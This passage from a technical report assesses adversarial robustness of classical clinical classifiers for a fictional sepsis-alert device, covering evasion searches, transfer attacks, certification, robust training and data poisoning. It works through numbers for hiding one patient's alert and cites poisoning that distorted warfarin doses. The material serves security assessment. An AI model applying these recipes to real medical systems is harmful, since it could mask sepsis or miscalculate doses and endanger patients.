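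Manufacturers could easily overestimate the protection this theorem offers, because it does not guarantee that any particular patient's alert would survive even a small change. The adversary's budget, c, is shared across the whole training set, so a budget of 10 SDs across 2,000 patients would average 0.005 SD per patient. Xu and colleagues note that giving every record its own budget could require a penalty as large as c times the number of records, which they consider overly conservative. However, an attacker on a hospital interface may be able to alter every patient's data.

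Adversarial training addresses that attacker more directly by giving each training patient a separate budget. For logistic regression, the worst-case loss has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives for an attacker who can change every input by up to c:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−ys + c‖w‖₁)),

where y is +1 for sepsis and −1 for no sepsis, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) gives the version for other norms. If the example patient has sepsis, the ordinary loss is 0.31. With c at 0.1 SD, the term c‖w‖₁ is 0.29 and the loss rises to 0.40. Training on this loss makes the algorithm trade some fit to the true records for distance from the boundary, so the manufacturer should check accuracy on unaltered patients as well.

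The best penalty also depends on how many features the attacker can change. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) compared linear SVMs in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, using spam and malicious PDF files, where attackers prefer to alter as few features as possible. They trained on 500 samples, tested on 500, and averaged the results of five repetitions. The most secure model penalised only the largest weight, which makes the weights more even and forces the attacker to change more features. An L1 penalty instead tends to concentrate the weight on fewer features.

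Demontis and colleagues measure evenness by dividing the sum of absolute weights by the number of inputs times the largest absolute weight. The fictional device scores 2.9 / (4 × 0.9) = 0.81, where 1 means that all weights are equal in size. The measure is only a rough guide to security. On the PDF data, one SVM was more secure than another even though its weights were less even, because the attacker could add features but not remove them.

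### Following the slope of a radial-kernel SVM

In a linear model, the best direction of attack is the same for every patient. In a radial-kernel SVM, it depends on the patient's position among the support vectors. Biggio and colleagues calculate it from the gradient, which for this kernel is

∇f(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x).

Each term in the sum points towards its support vector if that patient had sepsis, and away from it if the patient did not. The sum points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so an attacker who wants to hide an alert changes the input in the opposite direction.

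Suppose only two support vectors are close enough to affect the score of the example patient, whose standardised values are (1, 1, −0.5, 0) in the order of the earlier tables. One is a patient with sepsis at (1.5, 1, −1, 0), with an α of 1, and the other is a patient without sepsis at (0, 0.5, 0, 0), with an α of 0.8. With γ at 0.5, the similarities are 0.78 and 0.47, so the score is 0.78 − 0.38 − 0.2 = 0.20 and the device alerts. The gradient is (0.77, 0.19, −0.58, 0), so lowering lactate reduces the score most, followed by raising blood pressure, and a tiny change in creatinine has no effect.

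Dividing the score by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives an estimated change of 0.13 SD in each of the other three inputs. In clinical units, this is roughly a lactate of 3.3, a respiratory rate of 24 and a pressure of 113. The new score is −0.04, so the alert disappears. The estimate works here because the change is small. For larger changes, the attacker takes a short step, recalculates the gradient and repeats, moving the record back to the edge of the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

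This method can stall far from the support vectors, where the decision function is almost flat and the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. With γ at 0.5, a support vector one SD away contributes a term of magnitude 0.61α to the gradient. The magnitude falls to 0.03α at three SDs and about 0.00002α at five.

In the fictional SVM, the flat, empty region scores −0.2 and produces no alert. An attacker can therefore hide an alert by moving the record into that region, as a typing error did with the lactate of 35. Creating a false alert for a patient already there is harder, because the attacker has no slope to follow toward values like those of the sepsis patients.

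Biggio and colleagues added a density term to deal with this problem. For an attacker who wants a low score, the method minimises

ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where ĝ is the score or the attacker's estimate of it. The sum runs over n known records that the model places in the class the attacker wants. The function k measures resemblance to each one, h controls how quickly the resemblance fades, and λ sets how much it counts. For a false sepsis alert, the attacker would reverse the sign of the score and use records that trigger alerts. The extra term pulls the falsified record towards real ones, where the score is also better supported by training data. The route is less direct, so the attack may need larger changes.

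Biggio and colleagues' 2014 chapter shows both effects on malicious PDF files. They split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files into training and test sets of 500 each, repeated the split five times, and let the attacker add keywords but not remove them. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and no density term almost always evaded the linear SVM with 5 to 10 additions. The attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until that keyword reached its permitted maximum, then moved to the next. The radial-kernel SVM was harder to evade, but adding the density term made evasion significantly more likely. Against the linear SVM, whose slope never disappears, the density term made the attack less successful.

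A manufacturer could make the surface flatter by choosing a larger γ. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two SVMs on a two-input example, one with γ = 100 and the other with γ = 10,000. Both classified every test case correctly. Attacks that reached the boundary of the γ = 100 model either moved away from the boundary of the γ = 10,000 model or took many more steps to reach it. On handwritten digits and spam, a small decrease in γ could sharply increase how often the attack succeeded within 30 steps.

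Han and Rubinstein tested only resistance to gradient descent. As with the random forest, a search without gradients might still succeed. If a manufacturer reports that gradient attacks failed, the assessor should therefore ask whether anyone also tried a gradient-free search.

Xu and colleagues' treatment of kernels offers a way to prove that some changes are too small to work. They relate a change in the original inputs to the movement it causes in the kernel's larger space of features. For the radial kernel, this limits the change in score to

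|change in f| ≤ W √(2γ) ‖δ‖, where W² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ).

An assessor with the SVM's file can calculate W, the size of the weights in that larger space. If W is 3 and γ is 0.5, no change with a straight-line length below 0.067 SD can alter the classification of a patient with a score of 0.20. The successful attack in the example has a length of 0.28 SD. The limit holds for every method of attack, but it is cautious, since many longer changes would also fail.

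### What clinical data allow

The calculations so far assume that the attacker can freely adjust every number in a record, but real records must follow rules. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data and sorted these rules into three groups: inputs that the attacker cannot change, valid types and ranges, and links between inputs. They note that automated systems or domain experts can often easily detect a record that breaks the rules.

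If the attacker cannot change an input, its weight drops out of the formula's denominator, so the remaining inputs have to change more. The table applies this to the example patient.

| Inputs the attacker can change | Sum of absolute weights | Smallest equal change | In clinical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.9 | 0.34 SD | As in the earlier example |
| Respiratory rate and pressure | 1.5 | 0.67 SD | 3.3 breaths, 13 mmHg |
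| Lactate and creatinine | 1.4 | 0.71 SD | 1.1 mmol/L, 0.57 mg/dL |
| Pressure only | 0.8 | 1.25 SD | 25 mmHg |
| Creatinine only | 0.5 | 2 SD | 1.6 mg/dL: impossible |

An attacker could hide this alert by changing only the blood pressure, but would have to change it by 25 mmHg, which a nurse who has just taken the reading might notice. Changing only creatinine would not work, because the value would have to fall from 1.2 to −0.4, and a concentration cannot be negative.

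The equal-SD attack calls for a respiratory rate of 23.3, but staff record whole breaths. If the attacker rounds every change down to the next recording step, the new values are 3.0, 24, 116 and 1.0, and the score is still 0.20, so the alert remains. With values of 3.0, 23, 117 and 0.9, the score falls to −0.05 and the alert disappears. Rounding therefore made the attack slightly larger but did not prevent it. In a 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues handle such steps for a kernel SVM by comparing nearby valid records and choosing the one that best follows the gradient, provided that it improves the attack.

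Links between values restrict an attacker only if someone checks them. Many laboratories report an estimated kidney filtration rate, which they calculate from creatinine, age and sex. If an attacker on the network lowers creatinine from 1.2 to 0.9 but leaves the filtration rate unchanged, the two results contradict each other. The fictional device reads only creatinine, so it would not detect the contradiction. If someone alters the creatinine before the laboratory's software calculates the filtration rate, both results will be wrong but consistent with each other.

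A single limit in SDs also fits some inputs badly. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed", which alters only one field but changes the meaning of the application. Similarly, one false "yes" for dialysis could add 11 points to the German liver score. For a yes-or-no input, the budget should state whether the attacker can change it.

Attacks that ignore these rules can produce records that no working system would accept. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that an attack on network-traffic data put values as high as 247,739 into a categorical field. Restricting the attack to the field's valid values prevented this and added little computing time. Counting such records as successful attacks would make a model look more vulnerable than it is.

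A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe. According to *CaFA* (2025), earlier studies that enforced data rules reported low success rates and concluded that the rules make models more robust. Some of those attacks may have failed because they searched poorly within the rules. Newer methods build the rules into the search. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes one that turns each rule into a penalty, which the attack minimises along with its main objective, and another that combines this with a gradient-free search. Both papers test neural models, so their success rates do not apply to logistic regression or SVMs, although their methods for handling rules could.

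An assessor of a small classical model often doesn't need to rely on such attacks. If the score is linear and each input has its own limit, moving every permitted input to the last valid value within its limit gives the exact worst case. For the radial-kernel SVM with four inputs, a computer can score all 1,155 combinations in the earlier budget and discard those that break a rule. This becomes impractical as inputs are added. Even with only five possible values each, 22 inputs give more than two million billion combinations.

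## Small crafted changes against random forests

A random forest has no weights or gradient that an attacker could use to work out which way to move each input. The attacker has to search for the smallest change that alters the forest's output, and how they search depends on whether they have the model file or can see only its outputs.

### Boxes and jumps

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box, which is a range of values for every input. One leaf might cover lactate above 2.9, respiratory rate above 23, and any blood pressure or creatinine. The example patient lands in one leaf of each of the 100 trees. The overlap of those 100 boxes is a smaller box, perhaps with lactate between 3.45 and 3.65 and respiratory rate between 24.5 and 26.5. Every patient inside it reaches the same 100 leaves, so changes that keep the example patient inside this box cannot alter the 58 votes.

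A random forest's votes can change only when an input crosses a split value. Suppose nine of the 58 trees that vote for an alert split lactate at 3.45 and vote against an alert below that value. If someone lowers the lactate from 3.5 to 3.4 and no other tree switches, 49 votes remain and the alert disappears. A laboratory that reports lactate in tenths cannot record a smaller change. The same change would lower the logistic regression's score only from 1.0 to 0.94, and hiding that model's alert through lactate alone took a reduction of 1.67 mmol/L.

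Nine trees can easily share a split value because they all learn from resamples of the same patients, and tree software commonly places splits halfway between neighbouring training values. Every split between 3.4 and 3.5 therefore falls at 3.45. Ordinary measurement error can also move a result across that value, so the alert would disappear without any attacker if the laboratory retested the same blood and got 3.4.

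The number of votes is a poor predictor of how much a patient's measurements can change before the classification does. With 58 votes, at least nine trees must switch, but they may all switch at the first step down in lactate or only after it has fallen by 2 mmol/L, so a patient with 51 votes can be safer than one with 58.

An assessor also needs to test values inside the perturbation budget, whereas testing only its limits is enough for a linear model. Suppose the budget allows a lactate as low as 3.2, and four other trees switch to voting for an alert when lactate falls below 3.25. At 3.2 the forest has 53 votes and still alerts, so a test at the limit would miss the successful attack at 3.4.

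### Exact search

Scoring every combination in the budget works for four inputs but not for 20. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the search as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and every rule is linear. For the sepsis forest, the programme would contain:

- a yes-or-no unknown for each split value, such as "lactate is below 3.45";
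- an unknown for each leaf, which is 1 if the altered record reaches that leaf and 0 if it does not;
- rules that keep these consistent, since a lactate below 2.95 is also below 3.45 and a record reaches exactly one leaf in each tree;
- a rule that at most 49 trees vote for an alert;
- the size of the change, which the solver makes as small as possible.

The last item fits this form because the nearest point of any box lies on its edge. Each input therefore has a limited number of relevant distances, which the programme can express as a weighted sum of the yes-or-no unknowns.

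The solver either returns the smallest change or proves that none exists. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats the solver as the strongest white-box attacker and notes that it can minimise any linear objective. An assessor could therefore give a falsified lactate value three times the weight of a falsified respiratory rate, and could add clinical constraints.

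Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for a set of trees, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. They turn each clause into a small tree that adds 1 to the score if the clause holds and subtracts the total number of clauses if it fails. The score is positive only if every clause holds, so a fast way to find a positive score in any set of trees would also solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The argument also applies when the trees simply vote. If there are n clauses and we add n − 1 trees that always vote "no", the "yes" votes win only if all n clauses hold.

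Finding the smallest change that flips the output of a single tree is easy. A tree with six levels has at most 64 leaves, so a computer can measure the distance from the patient to each leaf with the opposite output and take the shortest. A forest is harder because the attacker has to combine leaves from different trees, and two leaves that each help the attacker may require contradictory values for the same feature.

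### Faster search through the leaves

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) searches over combinations of leaves, one from each tree. The method starts from a falsified record that already produces the wrong output but may be far from the true record. It then replaces the leaf of one tree at a time, keeping a replacement if the output is still wrong and the falsified record is closer to the true record.

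For the example patient, the search might start with a lactate of 2.4, where the device gives no alert. One tree's split value at 2.55 sets the upper limit of the record's present box. Moving that tree to its neighbouring leaf lets the lactate rise to the next split value, and the search repeats this until the lactate reaches 3.45, where one more step would restore the alert. At each stage the method tries only trees whose split values limit the record's movement, since changing any other tree's leaf cannot bring it closer to the original record.

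The search can stop too early if two trees must change leaves in a way that no series of single improvements allows. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from 20 random records and kept the best result. They compared the method with the exact solver on random forests, averaging over 100 test records for each dataset. They scaled every input from 0 to 1, and the changes in the table are the largest needed on any one input.

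| Data | Forest | Smallest change, exact | Smallest change, leaf search | Time, exact | Time, leaf search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 trees, depth 6 | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.008 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 25 trees, depth 8 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.054 s | 0.002 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.335 s | 0.041 s |
| Forest cover type | 160 trees, depth 8 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 72.2 s | 0.037 s |
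| Particle physics | 300 trees, depth 8 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 20.9 s | 0.011 s |

The exact search was practical on all five forests, despite the proof about the worst case. The number of trees alone did not determine the running time, since 1,000 shallow trees took far less time than 160 deeper ones. A manufacturer with a forest of this size therefore has little reason to rely alone on a quick attack such as the leaf search, which can find a small change that works but, unlike the exact search, cannot rule out a smaller one.

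### Comparison with linear and kernel models

Kantchelian and colleagues compared model types on images of handwritten 2s and 6s, using each image's 784 pixels as inputs. They trained the models on 11,876 images, then took 100 test images that every model had classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make a model misclassify it.

| Model | Test error | Type of search |
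|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 80 trees | 0.20% | Exact |
| Radial-kernel SVM | 0.25% | Gradient-based, approximate |
| Logistic regression, L1 or L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |

The forest and a model of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, were the easiest to evade under all four measures of change. The logistic regressions made over seven times as many errors as the forest but took larger changes to evade, so high accuracy did not indicate robustness. Kantchelian and colleagues plot the distances without tabulating them, so readers can rank the models but can't calculate precise ratios.

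The SVM appeared hardest to evade, but this result is less certain because the exact solver could not handle the SVM's curved boundary. Its distances came from an approximate search, which may have missed smaller changes. The comparison between the forest and logistic regression does not have this problem, but it used images, where an attacker can spread a change over hundreds of pixels. The order might differ for classifiers with four clinical inputs.

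### Attackers who see only the output

Without the file, an attacker must send records to the device and read its answers. Each record is a query, and what the attacker learns from it depends on what the device displays. The table shows this for the example patient, assuming that lowering the respiratory rate from 25 to 24 leaves 56 votes.

| Display | True record (58 votes) | Rate lowered (56 votes) | Lactate lowered (49 votes) |
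|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 58% | 56% | 49% |
| Share rounded to nearest 10% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Category, changing at 25, 50 and 75 votes | High | High | Medium |
| Alert only | Alert | Alert | No alert |

An attacker who sees the exact vote share learns that the lower respiratory rate helped a little and can combine it with other helpful changes. The other displays hide this small effect. Rounding the share to whole percentages would hide nothing here, because each of the 100 votes is worth exactly 1%. An attacker can also work out the vote count from a calibrated probability if they know the calibration formula and the display has enough digits.

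The earlier budget allows 22 possible changes that each alter one input. If the display shows the exact share, the attacker can measure the effect of each change in 22 queries. The effects may not add up, since one tree can test several inputs, but the attacker can use them to choose which combinations to try first. If the display shows only alerts and no single change removes the alert, the attacker may have to try up to 1,155 combinations. At a limit of 20 queries a day, trying the single changes takes two days and trying all 1,155 combinations takes 58.

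Zhang and colleagues tested Cube, an attack that moves a few randomly chosen inputs to the limit of the budget and keeps the change if the model's score moves towards a wrong prediction. On the diabetes forest, its average change was 0.159, against a true minimum of 0.103. It did much worse on the breast cancer forest, where its average change was 0.797 and the true minimum was 0.332.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs only the model's final class. The attack starts from a record that the model puts in the wrong class and repeatedly halves the gap between it and the true record until it reaches the decision boundary. It then tries many small random changes around that point and uses the ones that keep the wrong class to estimate roughly which way the boundary faces. It takes a step in that direction, then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the true record.

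On a neural network that classifies small colour photographs, the median straight-line change was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000, with each pixel scaled from 0 to 1. An older method, Boundary Attack, needed a change of 2.78 after 1,000 queries. These counts are for images with 3,072 inputs, so they do not predict how many queries an attack would need on a device with four inputs and coarse recording steps, where trying every value may take fewer.

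A forest's boundary, unlike a neural network's, consists of flat faces that meet at corners. An attack can stop at a corner where every short move along the boundary increases the distance from the original input, even though another part of the boundary is closer. Zhang and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on boosted trees, which have the same kind of boundary. Its average changes were 15% above the minimum on the breast cancer data and 39% above it on the diabetes data. On a larger model that classifies ten digits, they were more than eight times the minimum.

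In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli used HopSkipJump on a neural network that classifies heart rhythms from ECGs with about 91% accuracy. The median distance between the original and altered ECGs fell from 42.8 with a limit of 2,500 queries to 19.7 with a limit of 15,000. The researchers judged the changes to be slight but noticeable side by side at the lower limits, and less noticeable at the higher ones. No cardiologists assessed the recordings.

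They suggest limiting queries per patient, but warn that an attacker could use several accounts and that strict limits could keep patients from a useful service. In a hospital, a query may require entering false values in a chart, which leaves a trace. That protection is lost if the manufacturer also offers the model as a web calculator or provides test accounts with no query limit.

### Attacks that transfer from another model

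An attacker can avoid most queries by preparing the change on a different model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained a substitute model on the target's labels for 100 images of handwritten digits, then used the substitute's slope to choose new images for the target to label. After three rounds they had made 800 queries. They then crafted changes against the substitute and sent the altered images to the target.

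An attack that used a logistic regression as the substitute model caused a model hosted by Amazon to misclassify 96.19% of altered images and one hosted by Google to misclassify 88.94%. Amazon's model already misclassified about 8% of unaltered images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, and a comparable change to a patient's record might be easy to notice.

Papernot and colleagues also tested a single decision tree, though not a random forest. It was the model most vulnerable to changes crafted on other model types, misclassifying 47% to 89% of the altered images. Changes crafted on a logistic regression caused errors 87% of the time in the tree and 91% of the time in a linear SVM. Yet the tree was the hardest model to copy. After ten rounds with a limited number of queries, a neural-network substitute matched the tree's output on about 48% of test images, compared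 with 77% to 83% for the other models. These results are compatible because the transfer experiment used models trained on the same 50,000 labelled images, while the copying experiment had only the target's outputs.

An attacker targeting the sepsis forest could fit a logistic regression to public intensive-care data and learn that lower lactate and higher blood pressure tend to hide alerts. That model would not reveal the nine trees that split at 3.45, so the attacker would probably make a larger change than necessary and could only learn whether it worked by trying it on the device. Removing the probability from the display does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can get scores from the logistic regression instead.

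### Training and proof

Robust training accounts for small changes in the inputs when choosing a forest's splits. Hongge Chen and others published a method in 2019 that scores each split by the worst case within a budget. If lactate can change by 0.3, any training patient between 3.15 and 3.75 could end up on either side of a split at 3.45. The algorithm scores the split as if these patients go where they do the most harm, so it may select a split value with fewer patients nearby. That split may separate the unaltered records less well, which can reduce accuracy.

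Zhang and colleagues attacked boosted trees trained in this way. The smallest change that altered a result rose, on average, from 0.056 with ordinary training to more than 0.11 on the diabetes data, and from 0.22 to about 0.4 on the breast cancer data. These are averages, so small changes could still alter some patients' results.

Kantchelian and colleagues instead added altered images to the training data each time they added a tree to a boosted model. In 1,000 rounds they generated more than 11 million of these images, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, but they had to allow deeper trees to keep it acceptable. An attacker then had to change more pixels to evade the model, although it became easier to evade with small changes spread over many pixels. A manufacturer who hardens a device against one heavily falsified value may therefore weaken it against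 an intruder on the interface who alters every value slightly.

A certified bound is a proof that no change within a budget can alter the output. The simplest version checks each tree separately. Suppose 70 trees vote for an alert, and 12 of them have a "no alert" leaf that some permitted change could reach. At least 58 votes will remain, which is enough to keep the alert. For a patient with 60 votes and 15 such trees, only 45 votes are certain, so the check is inconclusive. The alert may still be safe, because switching all 15 trees together may require contradictory values, such as a lactate below 3.3 for one tree and above 3.6 for another.

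Tighter methods look for these conflicts using the fact that one record can reach every leaf in a set if each pair of the leaves' boxes overlaps. Zhang and colleagues report how such bounds compare with the exact minimum for ordinary boosted trees, again measured as the average largest change to any input.

| Data | Model | Certified safe distance | Exact minimum | Time to certify | Time for exact search |
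|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 trees, depth 5 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.91 s | 0.08 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 1.3 s | 29 s |
| Particle physics | 300 trees, depth 8 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 13 s | 52 min |

On the small diabetes model, the exact search was faster and more precise than the bound, which became useful only on the larger models. The bounds were much looser when the budget limited the total of all changes. With this budget, the certified distance for the ten-digit model was 0.013, while the true minimum was 0.207. Certification does not change the model, so it does not reduce its accuracy. These timings date from 2020, and newer software may handle larger forests.

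### Tests on biological and medical data

*adverSCarial* (Fievet, Broséus and colleagues, 2025) presents software for attacking classifiers that identify cell types from gene activity. The paper compares a random forest of 500 trees with an SVM, a neural network and two other classifiers on four datasets, one with 2,700 human blood cells and three with about 10,000 cells each.

One type of attack changed a single gene's value throughout a group of cells. On the blood cells, setting a gene to a very low or very high value within its normal range produced six successful attacks on the SVM and none on the forest. Extremely large positive or negative values produced 80 against the SVM and none against the forest, because moving a value further beyond the last split does not change the forest's output.

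A second attack changed one gene after another, using the classifier's scores to estimate whether to raise or lower each one. To relabel one type of blood cell, it had to change nine genes for the SVM and 290 for the forest. Even much larger changes, with 4,000 genes tested, had only a minor effect on the forest's overall performance.

This seems to contradict the digit experiment, in which forests were among the easiest models to evade, but the two attacks were very different. Kantchelian and colleagues found the exact smallest change needed, while Fievet and colleagues estimated a slope by changing one gene at a time. In a forest, such a change often crosses no split that affects the output, so the estimated slope is zero and the attack does not alter that gene. A better search might have needed far fewer than 290 genes.

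The classifiers also used different inputs. Fievet and colleagues gave the SVM a short list of the most informative genes and the forest more than 13,000. Altering one gene affects a model more if it uses only a few, so the result is weak evidence that a forest would resist attack better than an SVM on a device where both use the same four values.

A stable output can also be wrong. In some groups of cells, raising every gene's activity by half of its normal range of ranks did not change the forest's output. If a sepsis forest's output stayed the same after such a large change in a patient's results, it would not reflect evidence that a clinician would want the forest to use.

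The diabetes forest that Zhang and colleagues attacked is closer to a clinical device, with eight inputs and 614 training records. It classified 77.5% of test patients correctly. The smallest successful change averaged about a tenth of each input's range, so if glucose ran from 0 to 200 mg/dL, the attacker could need to move it by about 21 mg/dL. Neither this experiment nor the one on cell types tested a forest in clinical use or whether clinicians would notice the altered values.

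## Attacks that change the model: poisoned training data, retraining and altered files

Falsified and crafted inputs mislead the classifier about one patient at a time, but an attacker who changes the model can affect every later patient, even if all the input data are correct. The attacker can do this while the manufacturer trains the model, at each authorised update, or at any time while the finished file is on a server. Locking does not prevent any of these attacks, and it preserves whatever the model learned before release, including anything it learned from poisoned data.

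### How false records move each model

Training a logistic regression means finding the weights at which the pulls of all the training records cancel out. Each record pulls on a weight by

(y − p) · x,

where y is 1 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis, p is the model's probability for that patient, and x is the patient's standardised value for the input. A record therefore has the most influence if its label contradicts the model and its value is extreme. If someone relabels the example patient as "no sepsis", the record pulls the lactate weight down by 0.73. A false "no sepsis" record with a lactate of 17 mmol/L, 10 SDs above the mean, and average values otherwise pulls it down by almost 10. Lactate does get that high in some dying patients, with or without sepsis, so a range check might accept the record.

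Suppose the manufacturer of the fictional device trains on 2,000 genuine patients and an attacker adds 30 such records. If the genuine inputs are independent and roughly normally distributed, the lactate weight falls from 0.9 to about 0.2. A patient with a lactate of 6.5 and otherwise average values, who would have scored 1.7, now scores about −0.4 and gets no alert. Flipping the labels of 30 randomly chosen patients would lower the weight only to about 0.85.

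False records can distort a linear regression, which predicts a quantity, even more because its error on a single record has no upper limit. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tests this on models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous if the dose is slightly wrong. An attack that optimised the false records changed the doses of half the patients by an average of 139%, and those of a tenth of these patients by 359%. A simpler attack, based on statistics of the data, did less damage but needed very little information about the model. Both attacks also worked well on training sets other than the one used to prepare them, so an attacker may not need the manufacturer's own records.

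On the same task, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that with 2% poisoned samples, up to 22% fewer patients received an acceptable dose. These figures do not apply directly to a classifier, where a change in the score matters only if it moves the score across the cut-off.

In an SVM, a false record has an effect only if training gives it an α above zero, making it a support vector. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how an attacker can find a damaging record. The attacker copies a genuine record, gives it the opposite label and retrains the SVM with it. The attacker then uses a formula to predict how small changes to the false record would affect the model's errors on a separate set of records. The attacker makes the small change predicted to increase the errors most, retrains,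 and repeats until the errors stop increasing. The search stops making progress if the record's α drops to zero, which can happen when the record starts too close to the boundary of the class whose label it now has.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the method on linear SVMs trained on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. In their example runs, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, considerably more than a random label flip did. The results varied widely between runs. An SVM with 784 inputs and 100 training records is also unusually easy to alter, so one added record would probably have much less effect on a device with four inputs and 2,000 patients. The attacker in these tests knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, although a similar dataset could substitute for it.

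With a radial kernel, a false record directly affects mainly the scores of patients with similar values. Suppose C is 1 and an attacker adds a "no sepsis" record with the same values as the example patient, whose score in the earlier calculation with two support vectors was 0.20. If the false record receives the maximum α of 1, it lowers that patient's score by 1, to −0.80. It lowers the score of a patient three SDs away on one input by only 0.01. The final changes would differ somewhat because retraining also adjusts b and the other support vectors, and genuine sepsis patients nearby would partly offset the false record.

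In a random forest, each record appears in the resamples of about 63% of the trees, and random label errors mostly average out. In the leaf where 14 of 20 training patients had sepsis, flipping 5% of all labels at random lowers the expected number only to 13.6, so the leaf still votes for an alert. If an attacker flips five of those 14 labels, only 0.25% of the 2,000 labels, nine remain and the leaf changes its vote. Trees whose resamples contain fewer copies of the five records may keep their votes, but the example patient's alert disappears if nine of the 58 trees switch.

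### What the clinical experiments tested

An attacker would choose records for a purpose, such as hiding sepsis in one group of patients. Experiments that flip labels at random measure how well a model tolerates clerical errors. Two recent clinical experiments are closer to tests of clerical error than their descriptions suggest.

*Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* (Imam, 2024) used a public dataset of 5,110 patients, about 250 of whom had had a stroke. The simulated attacker had white-box access and saw from the model's explanations that age was the most important input. The attacker then changed the labels of 25 two-year-olds to "stroke".

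| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stroke cases found before | Stroke cases found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 88% | 88% | 24% | 27% |
| Logistic regression | 72% | 72% | 60% | 52% |
| SVM | 76% | 74% | 43% | 47% |

Imam concludes that the attack slightly degraded the SVM and logistic regression and left the forest almost unchanged. However, the number of stroke cases in the test set, which held 70% of the patients, rose from 173 to 190, so 17 of the 25 false labels probably ended up there and only about eight reached the training data. The false labels in the test set distort the comparison. Even if logistic regression had found the same 104 or so stroke patients as before, the 17 extra "cases" would have lowered its detection rate from 60% to 55%, most of the way to the reported 52%.

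Accuracy is also a poor measure for these data, since a program that never predicted a stroke would have been right for 95% of the original test patients. The explanations changed more clearly than the accuracy did. In one ranking, gender replaced body mass index as the second most important input. A manufacturer that saw such a shift between versions could inspect the new training data. The experiment is a weak test of an attack, though, because an attacker would gain little from false stroke labels on toddlers, and a simple query would find them.

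Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (*Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, 2026) studied models that identify Parkinson's disease, using data on 648 patients and 434 healthy people. They flipped 5% of the training labels, about 43, and left the test labels unchanged, which avoids the problem in the stroke experiment. They chose which labels to flip at random within each combination of diagnosis and demographic group, so the experiment simulates noise spread evenly across the data.

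The abstract reports that the forest's accuracy fell by 20%, but that result comes from a different test, which Muhammad and colleagues call label leakage. They added an input that matched a sensitive attribute, such as gender, 90% of the time, and they added it to the test data as well as the training data. The detailed poisoning results are for a single decision tree. Muhammad and colleagues describe the tree's accuracy as falling from 81.5% to 71.1% in the analysis by race, but their table labels these two columns as results without and with an adjustment for fairness. That adjustment had already lowered the tree's accuracy by several points before any poisoning. If the column labels are correct, the fair comparison is between poisoned and unpoisoned trees with the same adjustment:

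| Analysis | No adjustment, clean | No adjustment, poisoned | Adjusted, clean | Adjusted, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 82.1% | 81.5% | 74.6% | 71.1% |
| Age | 80.3% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| Gender | 85.2% | 84.5% | 77.1% | 75.1% |

On this reading, the flipped labels reduced performance by less than one percentage point without the adjustment and by two to 3.5 points with it. Muhammad and colleagues report that a forest degraded less than a single tree when they flipped up to 20% of the labels, which fits the averaging argument. Neither finding shows how well a forest would withstand an attacker who chose which labels to flip.

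Other work assumes a more realistic attacker. The survey *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) describes systematic poisoning of six conventional models for hypothyroid diagnosis, in which the attacker aimed to prevent the diagnosis. In *Resilient Linear Classification*, Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) define the attacker by how many sepsis and non-sepsis records (in this report's terms) the attacker can alter. The attacker knows the training method and all the data, and can put any values in those records. Their example is an intruder who can read everything in a hospital's data centre but alter only the data from certain vulnerable devices.

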